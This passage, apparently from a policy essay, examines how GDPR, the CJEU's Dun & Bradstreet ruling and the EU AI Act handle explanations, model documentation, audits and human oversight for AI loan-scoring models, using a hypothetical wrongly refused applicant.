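Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of high debt and late payments, but she has never paid late. In the United States, the notice should list both reasons, so she can dispute the record. A European bank might instead tell her that it would have granted the loan if her income had been 5,000 higher. This is true, and the CJEU accepts that such information may be sufficient, but it would lead her to look for a better-paid job instead of correcting her file. To find the mistake, she also needs to know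 that the bank counted late payments. Under the CJEU's judgment, the explanation must let her understand which of her data the bank used, and the GDPR separately lets her request the data themselves.

The officer sees the same late payments and has no reason to doubt them. Article 13 entitles the bank to the vendor's instructions, where she might read that the model is correct for 95% of applicants. That figure helps her decide how far to rely on the model, but it can't reveal a false entry in one file. She would have to show the applicant the entry and ask whether it is true.

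A regulator is unlikely to notice one bad record among thousands unless the applicant complains. It can more easily find a pattern of errors, such as the model's low accuracy for recent immigrants. An applicant from that group might be told that her credit history is too short. That reason would be accurate and sound sensible, but it wouldn't show her that the model often misjudges people like her.

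A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from the bank. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce equality law can request a system's documentation from the authority that supervises the AI market, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The Omnibus also allows banks to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it doesn't require a bank to look for bias in a model it merely uses.

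The table assumes that all three people receive what these rules promise them, including the duties that don't apply yet.

| Fault | Could the applicant detect it? | Could the officer? | Could the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late payments are someone else's | Yes, if she sees the entry | Only by asking the applicant | Rarely, without a complaint |
| The bank gives a reason that the model didn't use | Only if it contradicts something she knows | Rarely | Yes, by running the model on altered applications |
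| The model is often wrong about recent immigrants | No | Only if the instructions report it | Yes, if it has results for that group |
| The assessment was sound, but she would have repaid | No | No | No |

The limit in the last row applies to every form of disclosure. In the other rows, the person who can detect the fault often can't correct it. The applicant needs somebody at the bank who will reopen her case, and the regulator needs complaints to know where to look.

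### Documentation as a statement of contracts

Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models maintain, and documentation is the obvious place to do it. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its test results for different groups of people. Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed the year before, record who collected the training data and how, what is missing from it, and which uses the data suit. AI companies now release their major models with system cards, which cover both the model and its safeguards and can run to hundreds of pages.

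A test result in such a document, such as "The model is 95% accurate," isn't yet a contract because it omits the data, the task and the standard for success that Shen's contracts specify. A vendor could make it usable by stating that the model labels at least 90% of salaried applicants correctly, measured on this country's loans from the past two years, and that the vendor makes no claim about recent immigrants because it has tested only 40 of them. The bank can then check the 90% figure against its own records and complain if the model falls short. The bank also knows that it must do its own testing for recent immigrants.

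System cards mostly report what developers found in particular tests and give little assurance about other settings, as OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra. A bank that wants to use a chatbot to assess loans will find nothing in such a card about its applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use counts as the provider of the resulting system. The bank would then be responsible for the tests and instructions, though the start of this duty has also moved to December 2027.

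Developers often leave out the information that a contract needs most. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those filled in least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose somewhat afterwards. People may take account of cards when they choose a model, but downloads don't show whether anyone read the limitations or respected them.

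The largest companies also vary in how much they disclose. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, gave an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall may overstate the decline in disclosure. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, which is easier to establish than whether the disclosure is true or useful to a bank.

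### Explanations written for compliance

A company that must give reasons can choose them merely to satisfy the rule. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting looked like an explanation but told the customer nothing useful. Because explanation methods often disagree and none of the rules described here prescribes one, a bank could also try several and report the result that listed the least embarrassing factors.

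This is a strong objection to disclosure that nobody checks, and regulators could check it fairly cheaply. If the bank says that late payments led to a refusal, an auditor can remove them from a copy of the application, run the model again and see whether the score rises. She would also vary factors that the notice left out. If 5% of a bank's notices gave false reasons, a random sample of 60 would contain no false ones with a probability of only

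0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or less than once in 20 audits. The auditor needs access to the model for this, but the bank doesn't have to publish anything.

Access is also the best answer to companies that object to disclosure to protect confidential information. They fear that rivals will copy their models and that applicants will learn to manipulate their scores. Both fears are reasonable, but they are mainly reasons not to publish the whole model. The applicant needs her data and the reasons for the refusal, the officer needs error rates for the kinds of applicant she sees, and only the auditor needs to run the model. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, where an authority or court examines the secret material, fits this division fairly well.

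Disclosure through the courts is slow. The Austrian court found against the agency in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't explain what the agency had to tell the customer until February 2025, more than five years later. An applicant who needs a loan this month can't wait that long, so what a bank must tell her immediately matters more to her than what a court may eventually order it to disclose.

### Duties that users can't meet

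Disclosure can also move blame from the developer to the user. Suppose the vendor states in its instructions that the model is unreliable for recent immigrants and that an officer must review every refusal. If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the vendor can cite those instructions and the bank can blame the officer, even if she didn't have time for a proper review. If she decides 60 applications in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, when a proper review might take 20.

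Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it doesn't leave the officer alone with this duty. The provider must design the system for effective oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support ought to include time, although the article doesn't mention it. But the Omnibus has weakened a related duty, which was to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

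A fair rule would let a warning shift responsibility only to someone who could have acted on it. A bank that reads the warning about recent immigrants can commission more tests or stop using the model for them. An officer with eight minutes and no other evidence can do neither, so her signature on the refusal shouldn't relieve the bank or the vendor of responsibility.

Oversight may fail even when the officer has enough time. Article 14 is based on the assumption that people who understand a system's limits and know about automation bias can catch its errors. The loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju gives reason to doubt this, although its participants were not trained loan officers and had none of the preparation described in Article 14. People who know about a bias may still be unable to correct for it, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

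A regulator could interpret the requirement of effective oversight to mean that providers and banks must show that their oversight works. The bank would mix applications with known errors into the officers' ordinary work and count how many errors the officers caught. If they caught 16 of 20, their review would be a safeguard against errors of that kind. If they caught 4, the bank would have to reduce errors another way, such as through better testing, a second review of doubtful refusals or an easier appeal for applicants. The test would have to include faults like the other person's late payments, which look like good reasons to refuse a loan.
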